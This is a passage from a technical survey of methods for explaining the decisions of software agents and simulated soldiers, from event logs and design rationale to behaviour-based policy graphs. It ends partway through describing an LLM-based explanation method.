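In William Swartout and Johanna Moore's framework, Explainable Expert Systems, developers first write down the reasons behind a system as general facts and problem-solving methods in a high-level knowledge base. An automatic program writer then derives the working expert system from this knowledge base and records each step of the derivation.

Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates this with a system that suggests improvements to programs in the language Lisp. One suggestion is to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. A conventional expert system would have a rule that says so, and could not justify it. In the new framework, the suggestion follows from more general knowledge:

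* **A fact about Lisp.** `setf` has a more general use than `setq`.
* **A fact about maintenance.** Replacing a construct with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain.
* **A method.** To improve some characteristic of a program, apply the changes that improve that characteristic.

Because the program writer keeps the derivation, the system can explain that `setf` is more general and so makes the program easier to maintain. Paris notes that some programmers will disagree, and sees this as another reason to show them the rationale.

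However, this only works for systems that developers build this way from the start. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, by Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, reports that developers were slow to adopt such frameworks. It suggests that developers who mainly want the system to reason well may see little reason for the extra work.

Michael Wick and William Thompson took the opposite approach with a prototype called REX. They left the expert system unchanged and had a separate process construct the explanation afterwards, which they called reconstructive explanation. As Lacave and Diez describe it, the expert system supplies clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects which ones to pass on. An explanation module then searches its own knowledge base for concepts that justify those clues, and another module puts the result into English.

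*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the line of reasoning the system followed from the line of explanation the explainer proposes. Wick argues that human experts remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from other knowledge, such as textbooks. A reconstructive explainer can substitute a simpler approach when the user would not understand the system's own.

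The two lines may have little in common. Suppose an explainer has a record only of the delivery robot detecting a barrier and then crossing the yard. Using general knowledge about barriers, it can infer that the robot crossed the yard because of the barrier. It would make the same inference if the robot had chosen the yard for another reason. Wick describes the process as reconstructing "plausible connections" between the parts of the reasoning that the explainer can observe.

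Barzilay and her co-authors object, on more practical grounds, that REX has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to explain it. As a compromise, they propose giving the explainer its own model of the subject, which the expert system fills in as it reasons. They built this for a program that recommends security measures for computer systems. Internally, the program represents a defence with a relation between five things, including where the defence is and which kinds of damage would negate it. The explainer's model records only that a certain defence prevents a certain kind of damage. This is easier to understand, and it still comes from the reasoning that produced the recommendation.

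### An explainer built around a database

Core and colleagues could not fully follow Swartout and Moore, because others had already designed or built the simulated soldiers. They aimed for something between building another explainer for one simulator and building their own simulated soldiers.

Their architecture copies information from the simulator into a database, which the rest of the explainer uses. The user selects a soldier, a moment in the exercise and a question from a menu. A component called the reasoner retrieves the answer from the database, and a language generator inserts it into a sentence template. The user interface is a separate program that exchanges messages with the explainer, so developers can replace it without changing the rest.

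In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues describe the three kinds of information the explainer needs: the starting scenario, including the soldiers' equipment and orders; a log of what happened during the exercise; and definitions of the soldiers' behaviours, such as how they patrol an area or clear a building.

The logs are enough to answer questions about who, what, where and when. In a sample session in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, the user asks an enemy fighter about his health at two points in the exercise, less than two minutes apart. He replies first that he is unhurt and then that he has been killed. Questions about how and why also require the behaviour definitions, and the form of those definitions mattered a great deal.

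### Why the soldier can't explain the grenade

Consider a small team of soldiers clearing a room. They take up positions outside, one of them throws in a grenade, and then they enter. A programmer could write this as a fixed procedure:

```
clear_room:
    take positions outside the room
    throw grenade into the room
    enter the room
```

An explainer can use this procedure to describe how the team clears a room. It can't explain why the soldier threw the grenade, because the procedure only specifies that this step comes before entering. The purpose, to suppress enemy fire, was in the designer's head or in an army manual, but not in the program.

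Core and colleagues therefore argue against purely procedural representations. They prefer ones that state goals, along with the preconditions and effects of actions. In such a form, the same behaviour might look like this:

```
throw_grenade   needs:   team in position outside the room
                effect:  enemy fire suppressed

enter_room      needs:   enemy fire suppressed
                effect:  team inside the room
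```

The explainer can now match the effect of the first action to a precondition of the second, and answer that the soldier threw the grenade to suppress enemy fire so that the team could enter. If the program contains other actions with the same effect, the explainer can list them when someone asks what else the team could have done. It can also answer some why-not questions by looking for a precondition that did not hold. Winikoff's goal-plan tree contains much the same information, but the developer writes it for one agent, and the explainer doesn't have to extract it from someone else's simulator.

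The first simulator the team worked with, the Army's OneSAF Objective System, fell short of this. It stored larger behaviours in a readable format, but the basic ones were written directly in Java. These included the planning steps that decide which soldiers enter a room first, so the explainer couldn't give the reason for the simulator's choice. Other code made soldiers fire automatically whenever they saw an enemy, had ammunition and were allowed to shoot, so a shot might have nothing to do with their unit's task.

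### Three ways to import behaviour

Since simulators differ so much, Core and colleagues describe three ways to get their behaviours into the explainer:

| Method | Best suited to | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Planning systems | Easy to maintain, and robust when behaviours change | The simulator must already represent goals, preconditions and effects |
| Semi-automatic | Rule-based systems | Easier to maintain than a hand-built version, with fewer assumptions than automatic import | Someone has to find and label these elements in the rules |
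| Hand-built | Procedural code | Makes no assumptions about how the simulator represents behaviour | Developers must make every change twice, and an expert has to supply the missing goals, preconditions and effects |

Rules need labels because their conditions serve different purposes. A rule for firing a weapon may require that the soldier has ammunition, which is a real precondition. It may also check that no friendly soldier is in the way, which is a reason to abort, and that the rule has not already run, which is only bookkeeping. An explainer that treated them all alike would give some strange answers. Nothing forces developers to update the labels, but keeping them next to the rules should help developers remember.

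A hand-built version is riskier. If a programmer changes what the soldiers do and nobody updates the explainer's copy, the explainer will keep giving the old reasons. Even an accurate copy contains reasons that the program never used. A soldier could say that it threw the grenade to suppress enemy fire when its code has no such goal. That would explain well why the designers included the grenade, and it may be more useful to a trainee, but it doesn't report what the program took into account.

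### What it takes to connect a new simulator

Core and colleagues list the work needed to connect their explainer to another simulator:

1. Study how the simulator represents behaviour and choose one of the three import methods.
2. Write the code that imports the behaviours and logs.
3. Decide which questions users can ask. For each one, write an abstract version from which the explainer generates the English, and a query that finds the answer.
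4. Extend the sentence templates to cover the new questions and answers.
5. Build a user interface or reuse an earlier one.

They followed these steps for Virtual Humans, a simulator that teaches negotiation. The trainee plays an army captain who has to persuade a simulated doctor to move his clinic out of a dangerous area. The simulator already had explicit preconditions and effects for physical actions, such as needing supplies to treat patients. They could import these almost automatically, and found some bugs in the simulator's model while doing so.

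The doctor's attitudes took more work because they depended on hundreds of Soar rules. The team thought they could label all the rules by hand given enough time, but began with those about trust and linked them to English paraphrases. They also had to support 110 distinct questions. Some, such as "why did the negotiation fail?" and "why are you avoiding the negotiation?", could share an abstract form.

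This effort produced answers to why-questions. In one session, the captain admits that his troops are planning an attack, and the doctor ends the conversation. Asked why the negotiation failed, the doctor says he no longer trusted the captain. The trainee can then ask why the doctor's sense of shared goals with the captain weakened, and learns that the captain was committing to something the doctor did not want.

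The OneSAF connection needed a different kind of manual work. The version the team used did not log which larger task a unit was carrying out at a given moment, so they entered the mission's phases and their times by hand and combined these with the unit's original orders to work out the task. Gomboc and colleagues point out that this gives wrong answers when events depart from the plan, for example if the enemy forces a unit to withdraw. Some of this data also has to be re-entered for every run, whereas a hand-built description of a behaviour can be reused.

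### VISTA's two agents

Taylor and colleagues separate the explainer from the agent more strictly. In VISTA, a performing agent carries out the mission, and an explanation agent answers the user's questions about it. The explanation agent has no direct access to the performing agent's decisions or knowledge, so it has to reconstruct the situation from data the performing agent sends out.

The explainer is separate from the agent for two reasons. Debrief had made the agent responsible for explanation, which hurt the agent's performance. A framework for many kinds of agent also has to work with agents that may not be able to explain themselves.

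The explanation agent draws on five sources of knowledge:

* **Behaviour trace.** This is data from the performing agent, such as its current goals and the aircraft on its radar.
* **Design rationale.** This describes how the developers organised the agent and why. For example, intercepting an enemy aircraft serves the larger goal of carrying out the mission, and has certain preconditions.
* **Domain knowledge.** This covers facts about the agent's field, such as the range of a particular missile.
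* **Display knowledge.** This describes what is on the user's screen, so that an explanation can refer to it or highlight it.
* **Explanation knowledge.** This covers how to put together and present an answer.

The trace was not enough because users in an earlier study had asked about things it didn't contain, such as why the agent had selected a goal. When a user clicks on a goal in VISTA, the explanation agent combines the trace with the design rationale to explain which preconditions allowed the agent to pursue the goal, what the goal is for, what the agent might be doing instead, and why it isn't. Users can ask only about the current moment, but they can move through a recording to reach an earlier one.

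A separate store of design knowledge can supply reasons that the agent's code leaves out. For the delivery robot, it could include the fact that the corridor saves three minutes, which explains the robot's choice when both routes are open. VISTA specifies the form of this knowledge but leaves most of the content to the developers of each application, who have to write it for each agent and keep it up to date. If a programmer changed the preconditions for intercepting an aircraft and forgot to update the design description, VISTA could give the old preconditions as the reason. Debrief would be less likely to make this mistake because it reruns the agent itself.

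### How general the explainers proved to be

The published tests show how far each explainer got beyond its first agent:

| Explainer | Agents it explained | Why-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debrief | TacAir-Soar | Yes, by rerunning decisions |
| Full Spectrum Command explainer | The soldiers in that game | No |
| Core and colleagues' architecture | Soldiers in OneSAF and in Full Spectrum Command; the doctor in Virtual Humans | Only for the doctor |
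| VISTA with explanations | TacAir-Soar, for air-to-air intercepts | Yes, using design knowledge written for the agent |

Core and colleagues have the best evidence of generality. They connected the same basic architecture to three simulators from different developers, including one about negotiation rather than combat. But Gomboc and colleagues found that neither combat simulator provided the information needed to answer any why-questions. The system could answer them for the doctor in the negotiation simulator, because that simulator stated preconditions and effects for physical actions and the team had paraphrased its rules about trust by hand. The parts for handling questions and wording answers carried over most easily, while the reasons had to come from each simulator or from the people connecting it.

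VISTA's design is at least as general, but there is less evidence for it. Taylor and colleagues built one prototype, which six people used in a study. It explained part of TacAir-Soar, the same simulated pilot that Debrief had explained twelve years earlier. Applying it to a second agent with a different architecture would have been a much better test of a framework meant for a wide range of agents.

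All of these agents were also hand-written programs for military training, with explicit tasks, goals or rules. The tests therefore provide little evidence about agents without them, because the developers would have had no list of goals to import and perhaps no clear design rationale to write down.

Even among these similar programs, the quality of an answer depended heavily on what information the simulator provided. When a user asks a soldier in Full Spectrum Command where he is, the explainer can give only three coordinates. A soldier in OneSAF can give his distance and direction from a landmark, because that simulator provides information about landmarks. Gomboc and colleagues concluded that developers should plan for explanation early, since adding it later would require extensive changes to the simulator.

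## Agents built to keep records that any explainer can read

To make agents explainable, developers can decide in advance what every agent must record about its decisions and let each architecture produce that record in its own way. An explainer then needs only to read the record, whatever the agent's architecture. This approach falls between reading plans written in one agent language and importing behaviour from a simulator not designed to supply reasons. The agent's developers write down the reasons once, while they still know them.

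### The case for designing explanation in

Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024), in *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, argue that software engineers should plan for explainability from the start, as they do for qualities such as modularity and usability, rather than treat it as an add-on. In Harbers's early method, for example, the programmer had to add a logging instruction wherever the agent made a decision that might need explaining. If the programmer forgot one, probably nobody would notice until someone asked about that decision.

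They propose standardising events, the messages that one part of a program sends to others when something happens, rather than the architecture, because agents differ too much and the technology is still changing. Almost every agent senses, deliberates and acts, so its parts already exchange information in this way. Business software has also used events for decades and has good tools for storing and searching them. A common practice called event sourcing records every change to a system as a separate event, rather than keeping only the latest state. A developer can then reconstruct the state at any past moment, or insert an event and replay the sequence to see what would have happened. For example, a developer could insert an observation that the corridor was clear and check whether the delivery robot would still have gone through the yard.

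Agreeing on a format may be the hardest part. Rodriguez and Thangarajah note that FIPA, an earlier effort to standardise agents, has been stalled for several years, and they hope that a narrower standard for events will do better. Even with an agreed format, people can misread the contents. A temperature of 30 is ambiguous without a unit, and what counts as "high" depends on who set the threshold. "Corridor blocked" could mean a barrier or a crowd.

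### What TriQPAN records at each decision

Rodriguez and colleagues divide every decision into five steps, whose names make up the name of their design pattern, TriQPAN:

1. **Trigger.** An event starts the decision, such as an observation or a new goal.
2. **Query.** The agent looks up the information it needs, such as its beliefs.
3. **Process.** It uses this information to choose what to do.
4. **Action.** It carries out the choice, which may be internal, such as adopting a plan.
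5. **Notify.** It announces any change in its state and issues a record of the whole decision.

For the delivery robot's choice of the yard, the record might look like this, with invented ratings:

```
process    plan selection
trigger    review plans
queries    goal without a plan:  deliver(room12)
           corridor plan:  speed 1.0 x available 0  =  rating 0
           yard plan:      speed 0.4 x available 1  =  rating 0.4
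criteria   choose the plan with the highest rating
actions    attach the yard plan to the goal
```

Unlike the log behind the "Why did you do that?" button, the record includes the rejected plan and what ruled it out. It also explains the agent's choice on the morning when the corridor is free and both plans are available. The record then shows that the agent chose the corridor, rated 1.0 against 0.4, because it is faster. The developer has to supply the ratings, but the agent chooses by them, so the recorded preference is the one that determined its choice.

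In this pattern, a decision may depend only on its trigger and its queries, so the same trigger and query results must always lead to the same actions. If the agent has to respond to the result of its own action, the developer makes that response a separate decision, triggered by the notification from the earlier one. Decisions therefore form chains. For example, adopting the delivery goal triggers a decision about activating it, which triggers the choice of a plan. An explainer can follow the chain backwards, and an auditor can rerun any decision to check that it matches its record.

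### Querying the event store in SARL

Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into SARL, an open-source agent language that works with Java. They put it in the engine that manages goals, so every choice of a goal or plan produces a record without extra work from the programmer. The programmer marks which data are beliefs, and SARL can generate the code that emits an event whenever a belief changes. An observer component sends all these events to EventStoreDB, a database designed for sequences of events.

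To answer a question, someone first translates it into a short query program. One of the test agents fetches a bad cup of coffee from the staff kitchen. The query for "why bad coffee?" searches the agent's events for every update to its belief about the coffee. Each update records the new value and the goals and plans that led to it. The query uses these records to build a sentence saying, in effect, that the agent got bad coffee because it selected the kitchen plan to achieve its goal of getting coffee.

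Because the database holds the agent's whole history, a query can also cover many decisions. The SARL version can list the places an agent visited, or check whether one event always follows another within a certain time. A building manager could ask whether the robot ever starts a delivery after 6 p.m. A query can stay open while the agent runs and keep returning new answers. As far as Rodriguez and colleagues know, earlier explainers for agents handled only questions about single decisions.

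Users can ask why the agent chose a plan, why it didn't choose another, and why it preferred one to the other. Asking why it didn't pursue a goal works only in part, and Rodriguez and colleagues have not yet added questions about preferences between goals. When asked why it chose the kitchen plan, the coffee agent lists three plans with ratings of 30%, 0% and 0%. Rodriguez and colleagues call this answer obscure and point out that the record contains the details for a better one.

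The other test agent is a search-and-rescue drone with no goals or plans, only reactions to events. It flies to the closest object it has detected and returns to base when its battery is low. In the test, it correctly gave the low battery as its reason for returning. This test is the best evidence that TriQPAN works beyond goal-plan agents. However, outside the goal engine, the programmer creates each record by hand and types in the reason as text. If someone later changed which object the drone visits first and forgot to edit the text, the drone would still give distance as its reason. Rerunning the decision wouldn't expose the mistake, because the drone would take the same action again.

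### One log for three kinds of reader

A complete record may still be useless to the person reading it. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, start from the log of a Jason agent and turn it into narratives, which are sequences of events described in English. They propose three levels:

* **The implementation level** is for developers, and covers Jason's reasoning cycles, plan options and internal steps.
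* **The design level** is for software designers, and covers beliefs, goals, intentions and actions without the details of Jason.
* **The domain level** is for end users, and describes events in the vocabulary of the job, such as parcels and routes.

Formally, level *i* consists of three things:

Lᵢ = ⟨Eᵢ, bᵢ, ρᵢ⟩

Eᵢ is the set of events that can occur in the narrative. For each event, the mapping function bᵢ gives the lower-level events it stands for, and the explanation function ρᵢ gives the events on the same level that explain it. A reader can therefore read the explanation on one level without seeing the others.

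The drive across the yard would appear on the three levels as follows:

| Level | The event in the narrative | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Intention 7 created, current step `drive(yard)`; external action `drive(yard)` triggered; external action `drive(yard)` executed | Goal `deliver(room12)` created |
| Design | Action `drive(yard)` executed following intention 7 | New intention 7 created for goal `deliver(room12)` using plan "yard" |
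| Domain | The robot took the parcel across the yard | The robot found the corridor blocked |

A mapping rule combines the three Jason events into one design event. The domain row shows what a developer might write, following the paper's sketch for a household robot that refuses to bring its owner another beer. At the domain level, the robot refuses because of the daily limit on beer.

The barrier appears only in the domain explanation. On the implementation level, the explanation function looks for the most recent goal that belongs to the same intention. On the design level, it goes from the action to the intention and then to the goal, where it stops. The narratives at both levels include the new belief that the corridor is blocked, and an attentive reader may spot it, but neither links that belief to the choice of route.

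The prototype has no domain level. Yan and colleagues could derive the other two levels from the way Jason and BDI agents work, which is the same for every application, but the domain level depends on what each system is for. Someone has to go through the system's requirements, such as use cases or user stories, and decide which events matter to users, which events explain others, and which patterns of beliefs and goals they correspond to. The researchers left this for future work. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) had already described a domain level. The short version from May 2026, *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues), still reports a prototype with two levels.

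Adding the third may take more than domain knowledge, because the framework requires the levels to agree. If one event explains another, the lower-level events they stand for must be related in the same way:

if e′ ∈ ρᵢ(e), d′ ∈ bᵢ(e′) and d ∈ bᵢ(e), then d′ ∈ ρᵢ₋₁(d)

This safeguard is valuable because it would stop a domain expert from adding a plausible reason that the agent's log doesn't support. But the prototype's own explanation functions don't meet this requirement. At the design level, the new intention explains the drive, and that intention partly represents the Jason event "plan selected". Explanations at the implementation level use only goals, so they never include that event. Similarly, a domain-level explanation that mentioned the barrier would need a design-level explanation linking the belief about the corridor to the choice of the yard. Yan and colleagues describe their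 explanation functions as simple and expect to improve them.

The prototype looks useful for debugging. In one test, the researchers removed the line that tells the beer robot its fridge is full again after a delivery. The robot kept ordering beer, and the ordinary console output showed only the repeated deliveries. The narrative showed that the robot had chosen a plan that applies only when the fridge has no beer, which points to the missing belief that the fridge had been refilled. In another test, they removed the step that opens the fridge. The narrative included the failure to take the beer but not the closed door, because the tool has no log of the environment. The tool also can't answer why-not questions, and the researchers haven't tested it with users.

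### Vehicles and robots made of unlike parts

Many robots combine components that work on different principles. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator who asks it why it didn't stop. The car has a control component that follows the road and recognises obstacles, a rule component that handles common situations such as lane changes, and a planner that deals with unusual ones.

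The decision not to stop may involve the control component, the rules and the planner. The control component detects an obstacle but doesn't brake, because another car is close behind, and invokes the rules. The rules exclude changing lanes and invoke the planner, which selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. The underlying fault in Winikoff's scenario is that the image software failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because of the packages they were carrying.

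Winikoff gives each component its own explainer and its own "black box", a record of whatever matters for that component. The rule component's black box would probably contain the facts it held when it chose a rule. This design standardises the questions and answers and, unlike TriQPAN, doesn't need one format for all records. Questions and answers pass through a single interface, so the user doesn't have to know how the car is built. The investigator must be able to select part of an answer, such as "I could not perform an alternative manoeuvre", and ask about it. Answers must also refer to other components where necessary, so that the interface can direct the next question to the right component.

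The interface could send every question to all the explainers, keep a list of which component performs which actions, or have the car tag each action with the component that chose it. None of these options fully works for the accident, to which three components contributed. Explaining why the car did *not* do something is also harder, since there is no action to tag. Either the black boxes have to record the alternatives, or the explainers have to rerun the components to explore the alternatives. Winikoff presents these as research questions and hasn't implemented the design.

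*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) describes an architecture that avoids the routing problem because its central unit already receives everything. Components may communicate directly to avoid a bottleneck, as long as the central unit gets the same information at the same time.

The paper's example is a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. On its way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. The explainer can report the obstacle and show the operator the camera image. Such an image would help with the delivery robot that mistook a shadow for a barrier, because a person could see the error.

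An inspector could also ask why the rover *can't* go to a particular waypoint. The explainer would have the BDI agent process the instruction without acting on it, and might report that the waypoint is too close to a drum. This would let people check safety rules before the rover enters the building, but developers would probably have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle.

The architecture gives up some generality in return. The BDI agent has to make the high-level decisions, while neural networks are limited to narrower tasks such as recognising objects. A robot built differently would need a substantial redesign to use it.

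### BDI agents with learned components

That division of labour is becoming harder to maintain. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 works that combine machine learning with BDI or similar agents. Of these, 50 use large language models, and 81 use learning to represent beliefs, plan, or both.

How well an agent can record its reasons depends on where the learned component is in its architecture. In one of the surveyed systems, a decision tree adds a suggested action to a Jason agent's beliefs. The agent then decides whether to follow the suggestion or rely on knowledge from human experts. A log can record both the suggestion and the agent's decision.

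In other systems, intentions exist only as numbers inside a neural network, so a log can't record them in readable form. Agiollo and Omicini warn that nobody can validate such intentions, and expect future work to make them explicit. A plan that a language model writes as text is easier to store, but Agiollo and Omicini consider most such plans difficult to verify.

Learned components also make it harder to satisfy TriQPAN's rule that the same trigger and query results must lead to the same actions. A model's decisions may change as it keeps learning, and a language model's may vary from one run to the next. To make such a decision repeatable, the record would have to identify the exact model version and the results of any random sampling. Continued learning is currently the less common problem, since only 25 of the 98 works update their models while the agent is in use.

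### Explanations between agents of different kinds

An agent may need an explanation from another agent. AgentSpeaX lets agents ask each other for reasons, but only if they share a language. *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State* (Beaumont, Yan and Collier, 2025) proposes developing an ontology, a shared vocabulary with defined relations that programs can read. It is meant to let BDI agents, simple reactive agents and LLM agents ask each other for reasons too.

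Their vocabulary has the same three levels as the framework of Yan and colleagues, but "domain" here refers to four concepts meant to fit any agent, rather than to the words of a particular job. The four concepts are wishes, hows, whats and constraints. A goal is a wish, a plan is a how, and a rule is a constraint. Beliefs, actions, events and intentions are all whats.

In their example, car A brakes for a pedestrian whom car B has not detected. Car A is a Jason agent, and car B is written in ASTRA, another BDI language. The exchange has four steps:

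1. Car B asks car A about the braking, and includes in its message that it is a BDI agent written in ASTRA.
2. Car A finds the braking among its stored events and traces it back to an intention and a goal to slow down, and then to the belief that there is a pedestrian.
3. Since both cars are BDI agents, car A translates these Jason events into beliefs, goals and intentions.
4. Car B compares the reasons with its own plans, and may brake too.

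A BDI agent and an LLM agent might have to use the four general concepts, which lose a lot of information. For example, "pedestrian at the crosswalk" and "brake" are both classed as a "what", so only a separate causal link would show which is the reason for the other. Beaumont and colleagues concede that very different agents may be able to share only limited meaning.

Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, give a general reason for such difficulties. They define explaining as turning something, X, into a version X′ that is easier for an agent A to interpret:

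I_A(X′) > I_A(X)

where I_A is a score from 0 to 1. The same change need not raise the score for another agent, B. A list of goals and beliefs may make sense to another BDI agent but not to a reactive one, which has no goals of its own to compare them with.

The cars would also need an ontology, a common vocabulary for things like brakes and pedestrians. Beaumont and colleagues have not yet built it, so the exchange is still only a proposal. An earlier prototype in ASTRA can store events and generate explanations from them, but it lacks the shared format and protocol that a different kind of agent would need.

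### How independent of architecture the proposals are

Most of these proposals claim to apply well beyond what their developers have built:

| Proposal | Implemented | Said to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| TriQPAN | A goal-plan agent and a reactive drone, both in SARL | Any agent architecture |
| Multi-level framework | Two of the three levels, for Jason agents | Other BDI languages, non-BDI agents and LLM agents |
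| Winikoff's component explainers | Nothing yet | Systems with any number of components |
| Central BDI agent and explainer | Nothing yet | Robots built on various software frameworks |
| Uniform abstraction of agent state | Only the earlier ASTRA prototype, without a shared format | BDI, reactive and LLM agents |

TriQPAN has the strongest claim to generality, because its two agents make decisions in quite different ways. But the same team designed the pattern, extended the language and wrote both agents. To apply the multi-level framework to a new BDI language, developers would need a new logger, implementation level and mapping to the design level, but they could keep the design level unchanged. Reusing it would save a good deal of work, but nobody has yet reported doing so. It is less clear what developers would map to beliefs and intentions in LLM agents.

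A better test would be to run an explainer that works with one agent, unchanged, on the records of an agent that another team wrote in a different language. None of these projects has tried this. The approach also depends on developers being willing to build in the records, so it offers little help with agents already in use without them.

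## Explaining an agent from its behaviour alone

Anyone who can watch an agent can record what it observed and did, even if its developers never built it to record its reasons. People explain each other from much the same evidence. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that stops cleaning and drives away. An onlooker might guess that it is going to recharge because its battery is low. One observation can't settle this, but there is some evidence for the guess if the robot heads for its charger almost every time its battery is low, and rarely otherwise.

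### The case for ignoring the internals

The main advantage of explaining an agent from its behaviour alone is that the method works on almost any agent. A neural network that has learned to drive has no list of plans to read, and a company may refuse to show outsiders a program that does have one. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that audits of opaque systems depend on the goodwill of developers. An explainer that works from behaviour needs much less from developers. Theirs requires only observations of the agent's actions and of at least part of its state or what it perceives. Observations also don't go out of date as hand-written design descriptions do, as long as someone keeps watching the agent.

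Explanations based on behaviour alone can easily be wrong, because people tend to see purposes even where there are none, a few observations fit many explanations, and two agents can behave identically for different reasons. The methods below try to replace impressions with counts, or with references to a record that others can check.

### Counting what the robot does

A policy graph summarises what an agent does in each kind of situation and records what happens next. Gimenez-Abalos credits the idea to Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah, who published it in 2017.

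Raw observations, such as a robot's exact position, hardly ever repeat. The observer therefore describes each moment with a few simple statements that are either true or false, and treats all moments with the same description as one state. Then the observer counts:

```
P(a | s)      =  times the agent did a in state s  /  visits to s
P(s' | a, s)  =  times doing a in s led to s'      /  times the agent did a in s
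```

The first ratio describes the agent's choices and the second describes how the world responds.

Suppose someone without access to the delivery robot's program watches it set out for room 12 on 100 mornings. They note where it is and whether there is a barrier in the corridor. The counts, which are invented, look like this:

| State (robot has the parcel) | Visits | Action | Next state | Times |
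|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room, corridor free | 80 | drive into corridor | corridor | 76 |
| | | drive into yard | yard | 4 |
| Mail room, corridor blocked | 20 | drive into yard | yard | 16 |
| | | drive to charger | charger | 4 |
| Corridor | 76 | drive on | room 12 | 76 |
| Yard | 20 | drive on | room 12 | 18 |
| | | drive on | locked door | 2 |
| Room 12 | 94 | hand over parcel | delivered | 94 |

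The observer stops recording at the charger, at the locked door or after the delivery.

The graph is already enough to answer some questions, such as when the robot uses the yard. The robot does so on 80% of mornings with a barrier and 5% of mornings without one. Hayes and Shah's version was limited to questions of this kind, about single actions and the conditions for them. It couldn't be used to explain what the robot was trying to achieve.

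### Ascribing desires and intentions

To identify an agent's purposes, the observer in Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' method proposes desires and tests them against the graph. A desire d is a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of states and a_d is the action that would fulfil the desire in those states. For the robot, S_d contains the states in which it is at room 12 with the parcel, and a_d is handing the parcel over. The robot did this on all 94 occasions when it could, so the proposed desire passes a first check.

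Most of the time an agent is not in a position to fulfil any desire immediately. The intention to fulfil d in state s is therefore the probability that the agent will eventually do so from there:

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum covers every path p from s to a state in S_d. Since an agent can go round in circles, there may be infinitely many paths. The algorithm avoids listing them by starting at S_d and working backwards, passing each state's value to the states that lead to it and stopping when the amounts become negligible. For the robot:

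```
room 12                        94/94                      =  1
corridor                       76/76 x 1                  =  1
yard                           18/20 x 1                  =  0.9
mail room, corridor free       76/80 x 1  +  4/80 x 0.9   =  0.995
mail room, corridor blocked    16/20 x 0.9                =  0.72
```

An explainer can answer "why did you drive into the yard?" by checking whether the action made the delivery more likely. On a morning with a barrier, driving into the yard raised the intention to deliver from 0.72 to 0.9, so the explainer answers that the robot went through the yard to deliver the parcel. To answer "how do you plan to deliver it?", the explainer repeatedly moves to the next state with the highest intention and reports the steps.

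The method classes the robot's trips through the yard on the four mornings when the corridor was free as unintentional, because driving into the yard lowered the intention from 0.995 to 0.9 and no other desire is on the list. Suppose the camera had mistaken a shadow for a barrier. An explainer with access to the robot's beliefs would have found the false one immediately. The observer recorded that the corridor was free, so a sensible response to a mistaken belief looks like a pointless detour.

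Low values are easy to over-interpret, so the person asking sets a commitment threshold, C, below which the explainer ascribes no intention. With C at 0.5, the explainer ascribes the intention to deliver in all five states in the table, and averaged over visits, the robot goes on to deliver 97% of the time. With C at 0.8, this rises to 99%, but the explainer accounts for only 93% of the visits. The other 7% are visits to the mail room when the corridor is blocked, which is the situation people are most likely to ask about. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the states most in need of explanation are often rare.

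Montese notes that the definition is flawed because it mixes what the agent tries to do with what the world allows. The robot's 0.72 combines an 80% chance that it chooses the yard with a 90% chance that the door is open. A robot that always chose the yard but found the door locked more often could get the same score. Montese's remedy, still in progress, is to compare the intention with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach by choosing every action well. The robot's potential intention is 0.9, so most of the shortfall comes from its own choice to charge on those four mornings.

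Questions about rejected options remain difficult. The robot never drove into the corridor when there was a barrier, so the graph has no data on what would have happened. The explainer can at best compare the actions observed in a state, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that proper answers would also need a causal model.

### Two cooks in a video game

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. Most of the cooks had learned to play by trial and error. The researchers built the graphs from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps and proposed three desires: to serve soup, to start filling a pot and to add onions to a partly filled pot.

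In the best case, with a threshold of 0.5, the explainer could ascribe an intention to a cook 77% of the time, with an expected fulfilment rate of 91%. A counter separated that cook from its partner, which could reach neither the pots nor the serving area, so the same three desires explained none of the partner's behaviour. In another kitchen, the cooks who specialised in serving had an ascribed intention only about 15% of the time. The two figures need to be read together, because a cook acting at random also had a high fulfilment rate, but in that kitchen it had an ascribed intention less than 0.1% of the time.

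Gaps in the explanation can help find faults. In one game, the method ascribed no intention to a cook between steps 200 and 280. The researchers looked at those steps and found that both pots were full of soup and the cook needed a plate, but its partner kept passing onions. Later the cook stood next to the serving area, holding soup and trying to pick up an onion.

Another way to check the graph is to have a program pick actions according to the recorded frequencies. If the graph has captured what matters, the program should do about as well as the original agent. In the kitchen with the dividing counter, one pair of cooks scored about 108 points. When a program using a graph built from the simplest state descriptions replaced one of them, the pair scored zero. Adding the partner's position to the descriptions restored the original score.

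The intention figures hardly changed between these descriptions, though, which surprised the researchers. This is a weakness of the method, because a set of states too crude to reproduce the agent's play can apparently still give respectable intention figures. Anyone using the method should therefore run both checks.

### Decision rules put into words

Policy graphs give their answers as probabilities and lists of predicates. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, wanted ordinary sentences. Their method is now mainly of historical interest, but it set out a division of labour that later work has kept, in which one component extracts a compact account of the behaviour and a language model puts it into words. It has three steps:

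1. Record many runs of the agent, and train a decision tree to choose the same actions in the same states.
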